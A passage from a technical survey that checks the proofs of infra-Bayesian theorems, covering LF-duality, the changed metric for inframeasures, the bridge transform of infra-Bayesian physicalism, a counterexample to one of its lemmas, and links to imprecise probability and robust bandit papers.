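| inf f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| inf (f(n) + n) | Yes | No | Yes |
| The smaller of f(0) and f(1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new definition is narrower in how much it lets an expectation change. LBIT allows a change of any fixed multiple of the change in payoffs, but the new definition allows a multiple of at most 1. The coin from the first section no longer qualifies after its update, because rescaling left one a-measure with a mass of 1.2. Before rescaling, it qualified because the masses were only 0.30 and 0.45. Anyone applying a 2022 theorem to an older infradistribution may have to divide its expectations by a constant first.

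The third change is to the distance between inframeasures. For each payoff function f, LBIT takes the difference between the two inframeasures' values and divides it by the largest of 1, the slope of f and the size of f (its largest absolute value). The distance is the supremum of the result over all f. In *Infra-Topology*, Appel squares the size of f, though any power greater than 1 would work.

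A space with two points, A and B, at distance 1 shows why this matters. Let ψ(f) = f(A), and let ψ_k(f) be the smaller of f(A) and f(B) + k. ψ_k has an extra a-measure with b = k, which changes the value only when f(A) exceeds f(B) by more than k. For any particular f, this doesn't happen once k is large enough, so ψ_k ought to converge to ψ.

Under LBIT's metric, ψ_k does not converge to ψ. Take k = 10 and let f be 1,000 at A and −1,000 at B. Then ψ(f) is 1,000 and ψ_k(f) is −990, and their difference of 1,990 divided by the slope of 2,000 is 0.995. Larger payoffs bring the ratio as close to 1 as we like, and the same happens for every other k, so the distance is always 1. If we divide by the squared size instead, the same function contributes only 1,990/1,000,000. The largest contribution comes from payoffs of 10 and −10, which give 10/100 = 0.1. In general the new distance is 1/k for k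 of at least 2, so ψ_k does converge.

Appel had seen signs of this problem in LBIT. The post says that the values infradistributions give to every payoff function can converge even when the infradistributions don't converge in the metric. Identifying infrakernels with bounded continuous functions also required a technical condition, b-uniformity. Appel suspected that a different metric would make b-uniformity unnecessary, but expected other conditions to become much more complicated. With the new metric, an infrakernel is well behaved exactly when it is bounded and continuous.

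Appel writes in summary that some LBIT results are "either wrong or about the wrong topology", without specifying which are wrong, and that *Infra-Topology* replaces the whole section on the topology of inframeasures. Compactness is one property that changes. Over a compact Polish space, the 2022 inframeasures form a compact space under the new topology but not under LBIT's metric. Compactness fails under that metric even when the underlying space has only two points, because no subsequence of ψ₁, ψ₂, … converges.

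### Corrections that readers could miss

Neither Theorem 1 nor the topology section of LBIT has a correction notice. LBIT has edit notes elsewhere, including one that refers readers to the comments for a result about KL-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The comment with that result is the only one on the post, and the authors wrote it themselves.

In another edit note, marked as important, Appel asks for feedback on how to order infradistributions. Appel had ordered them by their expectations, which puts smaller sets higher, while Kosoy preferred to put larger sets higher. The choice doesn't make any theorem false, but a supremum in one convention is an infimum in the other, so a reader who combines results from different posts has to check which convention each post uses.

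In LBIT, Appel also mentions, as an advantage of switching to a-measures, that the KR-metric gives the weak topology for ordinary measures but not for signed ones. This is the fact behind harfe's counterexample. Unless Appel added the passage later, the authors knew this about three years before harfe's report but didn't fix Proposition 1 in the first technical post.

LBIT also changed updating. The August 2020 version kept the region where the observation had positive likelihood and added the region's boundary, because the result had to be compact. In a Polish space the region alone is enough, so LBIT leaves the boundary out. Later, in *Infra-Miscellanea*, Appel gave a much simpler formula for the entropy of a crisp infradistribution, which equals the largest entropy of any distribution in its set. Appel describes this as a theorem about the original definition, so earlier results about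 entropy needn't change.

LBIT's definition of an infradistribution still contains a slip. It requires the measures in the set to have a compact closure in the space of probability distributions. Taken literally, this would force every measure to have a total of 1, but the next condition in the definition allows other totals. The definition should instead use the space of all finite nonnegative measures.

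These changes affect the older results in different ways:

| What changed | Kind of change | What to use now |
|---|---|---|
| Duality from the four basic properties alone, on non-compact spaces | False statement | Add respect for decreasing limits |
| Theorem 1 of LBIT, with compact almost-support | Broken proof of a true statement | The statement as it stands, with a new proof |
| Inframeasures on Polish spaces | New definition | The four basic properties and strict continuity |
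| Compact almost-support | New definition | A compact set that may depend on the bound on payoffs |
| Distance between inframeasures | New definition | The metric with the squared size |
| The space that remains after an update | New definition | The region of positive likelihood, without its boundary |
| Measures "in the space of probability distributions" | Misstated condition | The space of finite nonnegative measures |

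A reader who starts from the other posts might not learn that the proof for Polish spaces failed, because only *Infra-Topology* reports it. In their notice on the introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa mention obsolete notation but no errors. *Infra-Miscellanea* opens with a summary in which the old section is called obsolete because of the new topology. But the summary presents the new topology as a minor variation on the old attempt, and mentions LF-duality only to say that its proof now extends to more abstract settings.

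## What infra-Bayesian physicalism takes from the earlier proofs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) cites LF-duality, the theorem from LBIT whose published proof failed. Lemma 1 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* uses it, and most of the later proofs use Lemma 1. This is harmless because IBP's theorems are about finite sets, where LF-duality has a proof of a few lines that doesn't use LBIT. IBP's own lemmas deserve more attention, since one of them is false as stated, although little depends on it.

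### Hypotheses about programs and physics

An ordinary learning agent predicts its own observations. If it believes a theory of physics, it also needs rules that specify where it is in the physical world and how physical states produce its observations. Kosoy and Appel wanted to do without these rules. In IBP, a hypothesis jointly describes the outputs of a list of programs and the state of the physical world. Γ is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs, and Φ is the set of physical states.

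A hypothesis is a closed convex set of contributions over pairs from Γ and Φ, where a contribution is a measure with total mass at most 1. The set must also contain every contribution obtained by removing mass from a member. The agent plans for the highest expected loss in the set. If payoff is 1 minus loss, a contribution with total mass 0.6 corresponds to an a-measure with b = 0.4, so missing mass counts as a loss of 0.

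To work out which programs the physical world runs, the bridge transform adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is a set of output assignments that the physical world doesn't tell apart. If α contains only one assignment, the physical world reflects the output of every program. If α contains all of them, it reflects none. A contribution θ over these triples belongs to the bridge transform if it meets two conditions:

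- The actual assignment y is always a member of α.
- Take any rule s that replaces each assignment y with some assignment s(y). Apply s to θ, delete the mass for which s(y) is outside α, and then forget α. The result must belong to the original hypothesis.

Intuitively, if the physical world doesn't depend on which member of α is true, exchanging members should only produce possibilities that the hypothesis already allowed.

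For example, suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The agent has no idea what the program outputs, but it knows how the lamp depends on the output:

| Output | Chance that the lamp is lit | Chance that it is dark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The program doesn't run when α is {0, 1}. If s sends both outputs to 0, any mass on a lit lamp with α = {0, 1} becomes mass on "output 0 and lit", and the hypothesis allows at most 0.2 of that. If s sends both outputs to 1 instead, the mass on a dark lamp with α = {0, 1} can be at most 0.1. So the probability that the program doesn't run is at most 0.3.

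A contribution that reaches this limit has output 0 throughout. It puts 0.2 on lit and 0.1 on dark with α = {0, 1}, and the remaining 0.7 on dark with α = {0}. In general, for one program with two outputs, Proposition 2.6 gives the highest probability that the program doesn't run as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. That distance is 0.7 for the lamp, and would be 1 if the lamp copied the output exactly and 0 if it ignored the program.

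The 0.3 is only an upper limit. The hypothesis can never rule out that the program runs, since a detail too small to appear in the description might depend on the program.

The construction also needs the agent to be uncertain in the infra-Bayesian way. If the agent were sure that the output is 0, a rule that sends 0 to 1 would produce something the hypothesis excludes unless α were {0}, so the program would count as running whatever the lamp did. When a reader asked whether ordinary probability theory would do, Kosoy gave the example that the universe always counts as running 2+2.

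### Why losses have to be monotone

A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs run and what they output. Suppose a program simulates someone suffering, and the agent assigns a loss of 0.9 if the program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't. Whenever the bridge transform allows for the program not running, it also allows for the program running, so an agent that plans for the worst case expects a loss of 0.9 whether or not the program runs.

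In general, replacing the loss at each α with the highest loss at any subset of α changes none of the worst cases (Proposition 3.1). The new loss never falls as α grows, that is, as fewer computations run. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require this of every loss function, which gives the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the principle implies that death is the worst possible outcome and that creating another copy of the agent can never make things worse.

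### What each proof uses

The two proof posts contain 22 propositions, two corollaries and four numbered lemmas. The table groups related statements. Every statement assumes finite sets, so the last column shows where a proof uses this assumption other than through Lemma 1.

| Result | What it says | What the proof uses | Further use of finiteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | Membership in the bridge transform is equivalent to a list of inequalities between expected losses | LF-duality from LBIT | – |
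| 2.1 | The transform exists, and forgetting α returns the original hypothesis | Lemma 1 | None |
| 2.2, 2.3 | One contribution is below another exactly when moving mass upwards (or downwards) connects them | Max-flow min-cut theorem | Finite graph |
| 2.4 | More computations might always run | Lemma 1 | None |
| 2.5, 2.6 | The rule for one program with two outputs | Elementary probability; Lemma 1 for 2.6 | Sum over physical states |
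| 2.7 | Each α contains only assignments that fit the physical state | Lemmas 1–3; 2.1, 2.4, 3.1 | Through 3.1 |
| 2.8 | A second application of the transform adds nothing | Lemmas 1–3; 2.4, 3.1 | Through 3.1 |
| 2.9 | A more specific hypothesis has a more specific transform | Lemma 1 | None |
| 2.10 | A coarser physical description can only lose information about programs | Lemma 1 | None |
| 2.11 | Physical detail that doesn't depend on programs adds no information about them | Lemma 1; 2.10 | None |
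| 2.12, 2.13 | Mixing two hypotheses can lose information, but not if their physical states are disjoint | Lemma 1 | Only two hypotheses at a time |
| 2.14, 2.15 | One can apply a known fact about programs before or after the transform, and drop redundant programs | Lemma 1; 2.7 | Through 2.7 |
| 2.16 | Treating a program as part of physics can lose information, and ignoring it can lose more | Lemma 1; 2.10 | None |
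| 2.17 | The transform is continuous | Continuity of five simpler operations | Essential |
| 3.1 | Monotone losses determine all worst cases | From scratch | Maximum over a finite ordered set |
| 4.1, Corollary 4.3 | For an agent separate from its environment, the physicalist loss equals the usual one | Lemma 1; 2.4, 2.7, 3.1 | Maxima must exist |
| 4.2, Lemma 4, Proposition 4.3 | How to split and mix beliefs about outcomes and other programs | From scratch | Sums over programs' outputs |
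| 4.4, Corollary 4.5 | The result of Corollary 4.3 for an agent with a computer | Lemmas 1 and 2; 4.2 | Through 4.2 |

(Corollary 4.3 and Proposition 4.3 are different results.)

The proofs for *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (IBP) cite only one theorem by name from an earlier infra-Bayesian post, LF-duality. They don't use the Isomorphism Theorem from August 2020. IBP has a finite time horizon, so there are no infinite policies to reconstruct from finite ones. The proof of Proposition 2.7 uses Proposition 3.1, which comes later, in the second proof post. This isn't circular, because the proof of 3.1 needs only the definition of a downward-closed set.

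Some of these proofs are short, and the proof of Proposition 2.10 uses only Lemma 1 and one substitution. Let t map each detailed physical state to a coarse one. To show that a coarsened contribution belongs to the transform of the coarse hypothesis, Appel has to check the inequality from Lemma 1 for every rule s and every loss g(y, x). Replacing x with t(x′), where x′ is the detailed state, turns this into an inequality that already holds for the detailed hypothesis. Anyone who accepts Lemma 1 can check the proof in a few minutes.

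Half of Proposition 2.16 follows from 2.10. Suppose two programs, A and B, each output 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit when their outputs agree. If we count B's output as part of the physical state, it determines A's output when combined with the lamp, so A must run. But if we ignore B, the lamp gives no information about A, so A might not run. Proposition 2.10 allows this loss of information when we forget B.

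### Why the two known errors can't occur here

On a set with n points, a signed measure is a list of n numbers. A linear functional multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. If every weight has size at most w, then changing the measure by a total of d changes the result by at most wd. Every linear functional is therefore continuous, which rules out the error in Proposition 1 of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. The KR-metric is not a problem either, because every function on a finite set has bounded slope.

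The failure on non-compact spaces required measures that are finitely but not countably additive. A finite set has no such measures, because it has only finitely many subsets.

LF-duality itself is easy to prove in this setting. Lemma 1 needs only the claim that a contribution θ belongs to a hypothesis Θ exactly when, for every loss function between 0 and 1, its expected loss is no higher than the worst case over Θ. Members of Θ satisfy this by the definition of the worst case. If θ isn't a member, a plane separates it from the closed convex set Θ, so some weighting of the points gives θ a higher total than any member of Θ. Raising any negative weights to 0 can't lower the total for θ. It also doesn't raise the worst case over Θ, because removing the mass at those points from any member leaves a member of Θ. Dividing by the largest weight then gives a loss function between 0 and 1 for which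 θ exceeds the worst case.

For example, suppose Θ allows at most 0.6 on a lit lamp and at most 0.4 on a dark one, and θ has 0.7 on lit and 0.1 on dark. With weights of 1 on lit and −0.5 on dark, θ has a total of 0.65, while the largest total Θ allows is 0.6. Raising the −0.5 to 0 increases θ's total to 0.7 and leaves the largest total Θ allows at 0.6.

This argument can replace the citation of LBIT, so a reader who wants to verify IBP can skip both the LBIT proof posts and *Infra-Topology*. Some proofs also treat "keep only the members of Θ that are supported on F" and "delete the mass outside F from every member" as the same operation, which they are because Θ contains whatever remains after a deletion.

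To prove continuity in Proposition 2.17, Appel also switches between two distances between hypotheses without citing a source for the step. One distance is based on expected losses and the other on the contributions themselves. On a finite set, the two are equal by the minimax theorem if we measure the distance between contributions by total variation. The largest difference in expected loss equals the largest mass that one might have to remove from a member of one set to reach the other.

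The proposition is true, but its proof gives a very weak bound. One step multiplies the distance by the number of points in the space of triples. With ten programs that each output one bit, there are 1,024 assignments and 2^1024 possible sets α, so the factor is more than 10^311. This makes the bound useless for estimating how much a small error in a hypothesis would change the result.

### A false lemma and some smaller gaps

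Finite sets rule out errors about limits, but they don't prevent mistakes about which objects a definition includes. Lemma 4 has such a mistake.

The lemma is about laws, which assign each policy a set of contributions over outcomes. In the simplest case, one builds a law from kernels. A kernel gives each outcome a fixed mass, and each policy removes only the outcomes it makes impossible, so an outcome that is possible under two policies has the same mass under both.

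Definition 4.7 combines a law with a belief about which policy the agent follows, using every kernel whose values lie in the law's sets. Lemma 4 states that mixing two laws and then combining them with such a belief never gives more possibilities than combining each law with the belief and then mixing.

For a counterexample, let Policy 1 make outcomes a and c possible, and let Policy 2 make b and c possible:

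| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First law | Up to 1 on c, nothing on a | Up to 1 in total on b and c |
| Second law | Up to 1 in total on a and c | Up to 1 on c, nothing on b |
| One member of the equal mixture | 0.5 on a, 0.5 on c | 0.5 on b, 0.5 on c |

The kernel with 0.5 on each of the three outcomes fits the mixture, but it is not an equal mixture of a kernel from the first law and one from the second. Under Policy 1, the mass on a has to come entirely from the second law, so all the mass on c comes from the first. Under Policy 2, all the mass on c has to come from the second. The kernel from the first law would therefore have to give c a mass of 1 under Policy 1 and 0 under Policy 2, which a kernel can't do.

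Suppose each policy has probability 1/2, and every outcome has a loss of 1 except c under Policy 2, which has a loss of 0. The kernel's expected loss is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Under the first law, the expected loss is half the total mass on b and c, so it is at most 0.5. Under the second law, it is half the total mass on a and c, which is also at most 0.5. Mixing the two laws afterwards can't give more than 0.5, so the lemma is false.

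Appel had shown that mixtures of kernels generate the right set for each policy. The proof then treats these mixtures as all the kernels that fit the mixed law, which doesn't follow. The post has no correction.

The error has little effect. Proposition 4.3 is the only result that Appel derives from Lemma 4, and it concerns two individual kernels, not two laws. For kernels there is only one mixture to consider, and the final calculation in Appel's proof works without the false step. Anyone who wants to use Lemma 4 for whole laws would need to change Definition 4.7 or find another argument.

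Other steps have gaps that are easier to fill:

- The proof of Proposition 4.1 picks a kernel with the highest expected loss, but the definition doesn't guarantee that there is one. If the available kernels give an outcome every mass below 1, none of them reaches 1. Adding the limits of kernels fixes this, because on finite sets a limit of kernels is also a kernel.
- Corollary 4.3 allows negative losses, but its proof assumes that multiplying a monotone loss by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 keeps it monotone. With a loss of −0.5, the product falls from 0 to −0.5. The corollary is still true, because replacing negative losses with 0 doesn't change the worst cases on either side.
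- The formulas in Propositions 2.5 and 4.2 divide by 0 in extreme cases, such as a lamp that copies the program's output exactly. In those cases one can choose the undefined part freely.
- Part of the proof of Proposition 2.11 requires y to be in α where it should require s(y) to be. Correcting this makes the inequality true.
- The main post states Proposition 4.4 with a belief about both policies and other programs, but the definition it uses only accepts a belief about policies. The proof post has the correct version.

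None of these faults affects the bridge transform's basic properties, and a careful reader can repair them without new ideas.

### Where infinite sets enter

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* implies that IBP's notation was designed for finite sets, and Kosoy and Appel confirm this. They require a finite time horizon, a finite list of programs and a finite set of physical states, and describe each as a simplification they plan to drop. Several parts of their post nevertheless go beyond finite sets:

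| Topic | What becomes infinite | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over hypotheses | Possibly the number of hypotheses | Defined; Proposition 2.13 justifies the definition only for finite mixtures |
| Agents of unlimited intelligence | The time horizon | Kosoy and Appel expect a proof to be possible |
| Continuity of the bridge transform | The physical states | Fails; they think a one-sided version holds |
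| Preferences about the Game of Life | The grid, so also the set of histories | Definition only |
| Preferences about diamonds | The states of a realistic theory of physics | Informal sketch |
| Quantum mechanics | The space of quantum states | An open problem in 2021 |

The prior is the least worrying of these. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and take the weighted sum of the results. If the first thousand hypotheses have 99.9 percent of the weight, the others can't change an expected loss between 0 and 1 by more than 0.001, so the infinite sum is well defined. But they justify the definition by comparing it with a single transform over all the physical states together. With infinitely many hypotheses, there are infinitely many states, which the finite theorem doesn't cover.

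Continuity fails for a more basic reason. Suppose a needle points to 0 on a scale if a program outputs 0, and to 1/n if it outputs 1. For every n, the needle's position reveals the output, so the program certainly runs. In the limit as n grows, the needle points to 0 either way. The highest probability that the program doesn't run is therefore 0 for every n but jumps to 1 in the limit.

Compactness preserves LF-duality but doesn't prevent this failure, since the needle's scale is compact. The finite proof breaks down because the bridge transform requires intersections of sets. For example, the contributions with all their mass at 1/n and those with all their mass at 0 share only the zero contribution, but in the limit the two sets are the same. The bound for intersections in Proposition 2.17 is proportional to the number of points, so it doesn't constrain them on an infinite space.

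*Infra-Bayesian Logic* also reports failures of continuity on compact spaces. These are limitations of the theory, so a better proof wouldn't remove them.

An infinite version of IBP also needs new definitions before anyone can prove much about it. On a finite set, α can be any subset of Γ and s can be any function. On an infinite set, some subsets and functions have no well-defined probabilities, so the definitions have to specify which ones are allowed. Kosoy and Appel said in 2021 that they had got as far as countable products of finite sets. These products are compact, so duality should hold there, but the finite proofs don't establish the other properties.

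### From LBIT to The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs

IBP borrows a construction from *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* to translate an ordinary law into a physicalist hypothesis. The construction combines total uncertainty about the policy with the law's beliefs about outcomes. The second IBP post proves the properties it needs of this construction on finite sets, and its proofs depend much less on LBIT than the theorems for the infinite case in *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*.

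*Proofs Theorem 1* relies heavily on Lemma 2 of LBIT, which limits how far the expectations of two payoff functions f and g can differ when the functions are close on a compact set C. The lemma has a short proof that uses neither LF-duality nor a distance between infradistributions. Let δ be the largest gap between f and g on C. Wherever f is more than δ away from g, move it towards g until the gap is δ, and call the resulting function h. Then h is within δ of g everywhere and equals f on C. Replacing g with h therefore changes the expectation by at most δ, and replacing h with f changes it only through payoffs outside C.

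The lemma therefore still holds under LBIT's definitions. Under the 2022 definition, a similar estimate holds, but only for payoffs within a chosen bound. The induction in *Proofs Theorem 1* can probably be adapted, but it uses the expected payoff at one stage as a payoff function at the previous stage, so the bound has to cover those expectations too.

*Proofs theorems 2 3*, which covers two more theorems from *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, also relies on the domain theory post from March 2021. One step uses a sequence of policies that converges to a policy π∞. For each m, it uses a function that equals the usual payoff for π∞ and for the policies from the mth onwards, and 1 (or infinity) for all others. The function rises as m grows because fewer policies keep their usual payoff.

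These functions can jump, so Appel uses Proposition 3 of the domain theory post to write each one as the limit of a rising sequence of bounded continuous functions. This step doesn't depend on anything that *Infra-Topology* changed. On any metric space, a standard construction gives such a sequence for any function f that is bounded below and never jumps upwards in the limit. The nth function's value at x is the lowest value of f(z) + n × (distance from x to z) over all points z, capped at n.

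Expectations must also commute with increasing limits. If the limit is bounded and continuous, compact almost-support is enough, because the functions converge uniformly on the compact set by Dini's theorem and Lemma 2 controls the error outside that set.

| Earlier result | Where *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* needs it | Effect of *Infra-Topology* |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 2 of LBIT | Theorem 1 | Stands under the old definition; needs a bound on payoffs under the new one |
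| LF-duality on Polish spaces | Wherever a set has to be recovered from expectations | True with compact almost-support, but needs the new proof |
| LBIT proofs reused word for word | Properties of the products in Theorem 1 | Depends on whether they use LBIT's distance or its exact form of compact almost-support |
| Proposition 3 of the domain theory post | A step in the proofs of Theorems 2 and 3 | None |

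The reused proofs take the most work to verify, because a reader has to check each one separately against *Infra-Topology*. IBP's finite theorems don't depend on the results of those checks.

### Later work and the objection to monotonicity

In a review about a year after publication, Kosoy wrote that the IBP post was still largely up to date. She had mostly been working on performance guarantees for simpler learning problems and had made little progress on IBP's open questions, but she had found no new problems with the framework. She also noted that PreDCA, her proposal for aligning AI systems, depends on IBP. Her review adds little evidence about the proofs because it is about the theory and its uses, and it doesn't mention Lemma 4.

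Kosoy considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to IBP. People can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than none, but a monotone agent can't rank outcomes that way. Every solution she knew of required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion. One possibility she and Appel had suggested is that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another is that no agent can be sure death is final, so it might rank death above the worst outcome.

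This objection is compatible with every proof being correct. If Propositions 2.4 and 3.1 are true, monotonicity follows from the definitions, and checking the proofs more carefully will only confirm that. Someone who finds monotonicity unacceptable would have to reject one of the definitions.

Kosoy and Appel considered simply changing the bridge transform to keep only the largest sets α it allows. This removes the possibility that more computations run, but it breaks Propositions 2.9 and 2.10. Suppose a lamp copies the output of a program. In a description that includes the lamp, the program runs. If a coarser description leaves the lamp out, the changed transform would imply that the program doesn't run. Learning about the lamp would then contradict the coarser description instead of refining it.

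*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which it calls the biggest limitation of the earlier formulation. The 2021 theorems don't automatically apply to these definitions. If the new theory kept both a downward-closed transform and the old way of calculating worst-case losses, Proposition 3.1 would bring monotonicity back. The proofs of Propositions 2.7, 2.8 and 4.1 also use downward closure, so those results need new proofs in the new theory.

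Yegreg's 2024 post on quantum mechanics addresses another of the original open questions. A quantum system has a density matrix, a table of complex numbers that gives the probabilities of measurement results, instead of an ordinary distribution over physical states. The 2021 propositions apply directly only to finite sets, such as the possible results of a few measurements on a single quantum bit. They don't directly cover a particle's position on a line, which has infinitely many possible values.

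Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. She argues that an agent can't in general learn which hypothesis about the physical world is true, because a single experiment might do irreversible harm. But with enough computing power, it can learn facts about programs if running them has no side effects. The proposal matters for the 2021 definition of what would happen if the agent followed a different policy, which Kosoy and Appel called tentative because they had only one result to support it. They hoped that theorems about learning would justify it.

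## How to check a result today

Anyone who needs a particular infra-Bayesian theorem may be able to avoid the 2020 proof posts, because there may be a newer proof or the theorem may be a known result under another name. Testing the statement on a small space takes minutes and can expose an error that is easy to miss in a long proof. A machine-checked proof gives the most certainty but takes the most work, so it makes sense to try it last.

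### Find a newer proof

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a good place to start, since Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend it over their own introduction. Gelb matches two of her results to numbered propositions in the old proof posts. Both results are about crisp causal laws, which are hypotheses that start from a set of environments and give each policy a credal set over possible histories. She assumes that there are finitely many actions and observations and that losses lie between 0 and 1, and she uses no b terms.

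Gelb's Corollary 1 corresponds to the old Proposition 5. It guarantees that an agent with a prior over such hypotheses has a best policy. Such a policy doesn't always exist. Suppose the loss is 1/n if the agent first presses a button at step n, and 1 if it never does. The agent can always reduce its loss by pressing later, as long as it eventually presses, so no policy is best. Corollary 1 excludes this case by requiring a continuous loss. Policies that wait longer and longer converge to the policy that never presses the button, so their losses would have to converge to 1, but here they converge to 0. Gelb shows that when the loss is continuous, the worst-case loss changes continuously with the policy. The space of policies is compact, so some policy attains the minimum.

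Gelb's Proposition 3 corresponds to the old Proposition 12. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is its worst-case loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves. A family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, learns a hypothesis if its regret tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The proposition states that if some family learns every hypothesis in a countable list, then so does any family that is optimal under a prior with positive weight on each hypothesis. Gelb takes one equation from the old proof and argues the rest differently, so her proof is partly independent.

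Gelb's argument also has a small gap. Gelb supposes that the optimal policies fail to learn some hypothesis, then assumes that the regret under each hypothesis has a limit as γ approaches 1. But the regret could keep oscillating between 0 and 0.2.

The proof can be repaired without limits. If the hypothesis has weight 0.1, the supposedly optimal policy's average regret under the prior keeps returning to at least 0.02, because regret is never negative. Eventually, the policies that do learn have an average regret that stays below 0.02, so for some γ they have lower average regret than the supposedly optimal policy. They then also have lower average loss, since the part subtracted from loss to get regret doesn't depend on the policy. This contradicts optimality, so the proposition is true.

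Kosoy and Marcus Ogren gave feedback on a draft of these proofs. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb also thanks Hannah Gabor and Changyan Wang for comments on the writing and clarity of the opening post. MIRI commissioned the work, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, the research group Kosoy and Appel belong to. The acknowledgements don't show that anyone outside the project checked the new proofs line by line.

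The sequence stays with credal sets until its fifth part, which introduces contributions. A result about general a-measures may have no newer proof there.

### Papers that start afresh

Kosoy and Appel have also written papers that don't seem to rely on the old posts. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and sees an outcome. A hypothesis gives each arm a credal set, and an adversary chooses the actual distribution from that set in every round. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is the gap between its reward and the best reward it could have guaranteed if it had known.

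In one of Kosoy's examples, the arms are settings for a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but they switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. An ordinary stochastic model would require a fixed probability for each destination. Kosoy's model assumes only that the expected total is fixed, though the agent doesn't know it in advance. Her main theorem bounds the regret after N rounds by √N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

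An earlier version, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), was her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in July 2025, eight months after she submitted it. She proves the results in the paper's appendices, and its reference list contains no forum posts. An error in the 2020 proofs would therefore not affect this theorem.

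Refereeing didn't remove every gap. Lemma 38 concerns a distribution on a finite set whose points are divided into groups. According to the lemma, given new totals for the groups, some distribution has those totals and is exactly as far from the original as the new totals are from the old ones. Kosoy's proof rescales the mass within each group, so it divides by the group's old total, which may be 0.

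For example, suppose points 1 and 2 form one group and point 3 forms another. The original distribution puts all its mass on point 3, and the new group totals are 0.3 and 0.7. The first group has no mass to rescale, so we can put 0.3 on point 1 and 0.7 on point 3. The absolute changes sum to 0.6 for both the points and the groups, as the lemma requires. The same idea works in general, so the lemma is true.

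*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalises this setting to include reinforcement learning. It defines its central object, a credal set under another name, at the start. The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) published it that year. According to a reply under the LessWrong announcement, *Infra-Bayesian Decision Estimation Theory*, the results take up the first 13 pages and the rest is proofs. The published version has 83 pages, so the referees had about 70 pages of proof to check.

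COLT also published a related paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), in which a learner can predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. *Ambiguous Online Learning* cites both of the earlier papers.

In their October 2026 preprint, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak return to bandits and look for a fast algorithm. They take a condition on hypotheses from the refereed bandits paper. They also cite another work by Kosoy for a side remark about finitely many arms, but that remark has a short proof.

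When a proof relies on a source that is hard to find or check, it is worth trying to prove the cited step directly. For example, suppose the best arm for the true hypothesis guarantees an expected reward of 0.6. Playing that arm in any round would earn at least 0.6 on average, whatever the adversary does. Exp3, a standard algorithm, earns nearly as much in total as any single arm would have, even against an adversary, so it earns nearly 0.6 per round or more.

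All of these papers are about learning. They let a reader avoid the old theorems but do little to confirm them. Someone who needs LF-duality, for example, has to look elsewhere.

### Look for the theorem under another name

Much of infra-Bayesianism has close relatives in older fields. Kosoy and Pathak trace credal sets to Isaac Levi and the general theory of imprecise probability to Peter Walley. They credit Gilboa and Schmeidler with deriving worst-case planning from axioms about preferences. A search with the older terms in this table is more likely to find a textbook proof:

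| Infra-Bayesian term | Term to search for |
|---|---|
| Expectation of a crisp infradistribution | Coherent lower prevision |
| Planning against Murphy | Maxmin expected utility |
| Expectation when every measure has a total of 1 | Convex risk measure, with the sign reversed |
| b | Penalty |
| LF-duality | Dual or robust representation |
| Antiscott-continuity | Continuity from above |
| Crisp supra-Markov decision process | Robust Markov decision process |

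A coherent lower prevision assigns a value to every bounded payoff function and obeys three rules. The value is never below the lowest payoff. Multiplying the payoffs by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number. The value of two bets together is at least the sum of their separate values, as with the coin from the first section, where the bets were worth 0.30 and 0.55 separately and 1 together.

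Walley's duality theorem represents every coherent lower prevision as the worst case over a closed convex set of probabilities, though those probabilities may be only finitely additive. The functional lim inf f(n), a counterexample to LF-duality on non-compact spaces, satisfies all three rules. Comparing LF-duality with Walley's theorem could therefore have revealed the problem in 2020.

Convex risk measures come from finance, where they give the capital that a risky position requires. They allow a penalty for each distribution, which corresponds to b. Adding a guaranteed gain of 1 to the position reduces the required capital by exactly 1. The functional inf (f(n) + n) from the discussion of LBIT is a convex risk measure with its sign reversed.

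Textbook theorems that represent a risk measure with ordinary measures commonly require continuity from above, which means that when payoffs decrease to a limit, their values converge to the value of that limit. Appel's repair in 2022 uses the same idea. The textbook theorems often assume a fixed reference distribution and ignore events that have probability 0 under it. Before citing one, a reader should check that its payoff functions and its notion of a limit match the infra-Bayesian ones.

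There is another mismatch to deal with. An a-measure can have a total below 1, while the theory of convex risk measures uses probability distributions. We can fix this by adding one extra point to the space. Let ψ be a functional on bounded continuous payoff functions that has the four basic properties from *Infra-Topology*. If f is a payoff function on the original space and y is the payoff at the extra point, define

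H(f, y) = ψ(f − y) + y

Adding a constant c to every payoff leaves f − y unchanged, so it raises H by c. H is concave because ψ is. Raising f can't lower H, and neither can raising y. Since ψ is 1-Lipschitz, raising y by d lowers ψ(f − y) by at most d, and the final term offsets this. H is therefore a convex risk measure with its sign reversed. It also respects decreasing limits if ψ does, and setting y = 0 recovers ψ.

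The updated coin from the first section shows what the extra point means. If heads pays x, its two a-measures before rescaling give

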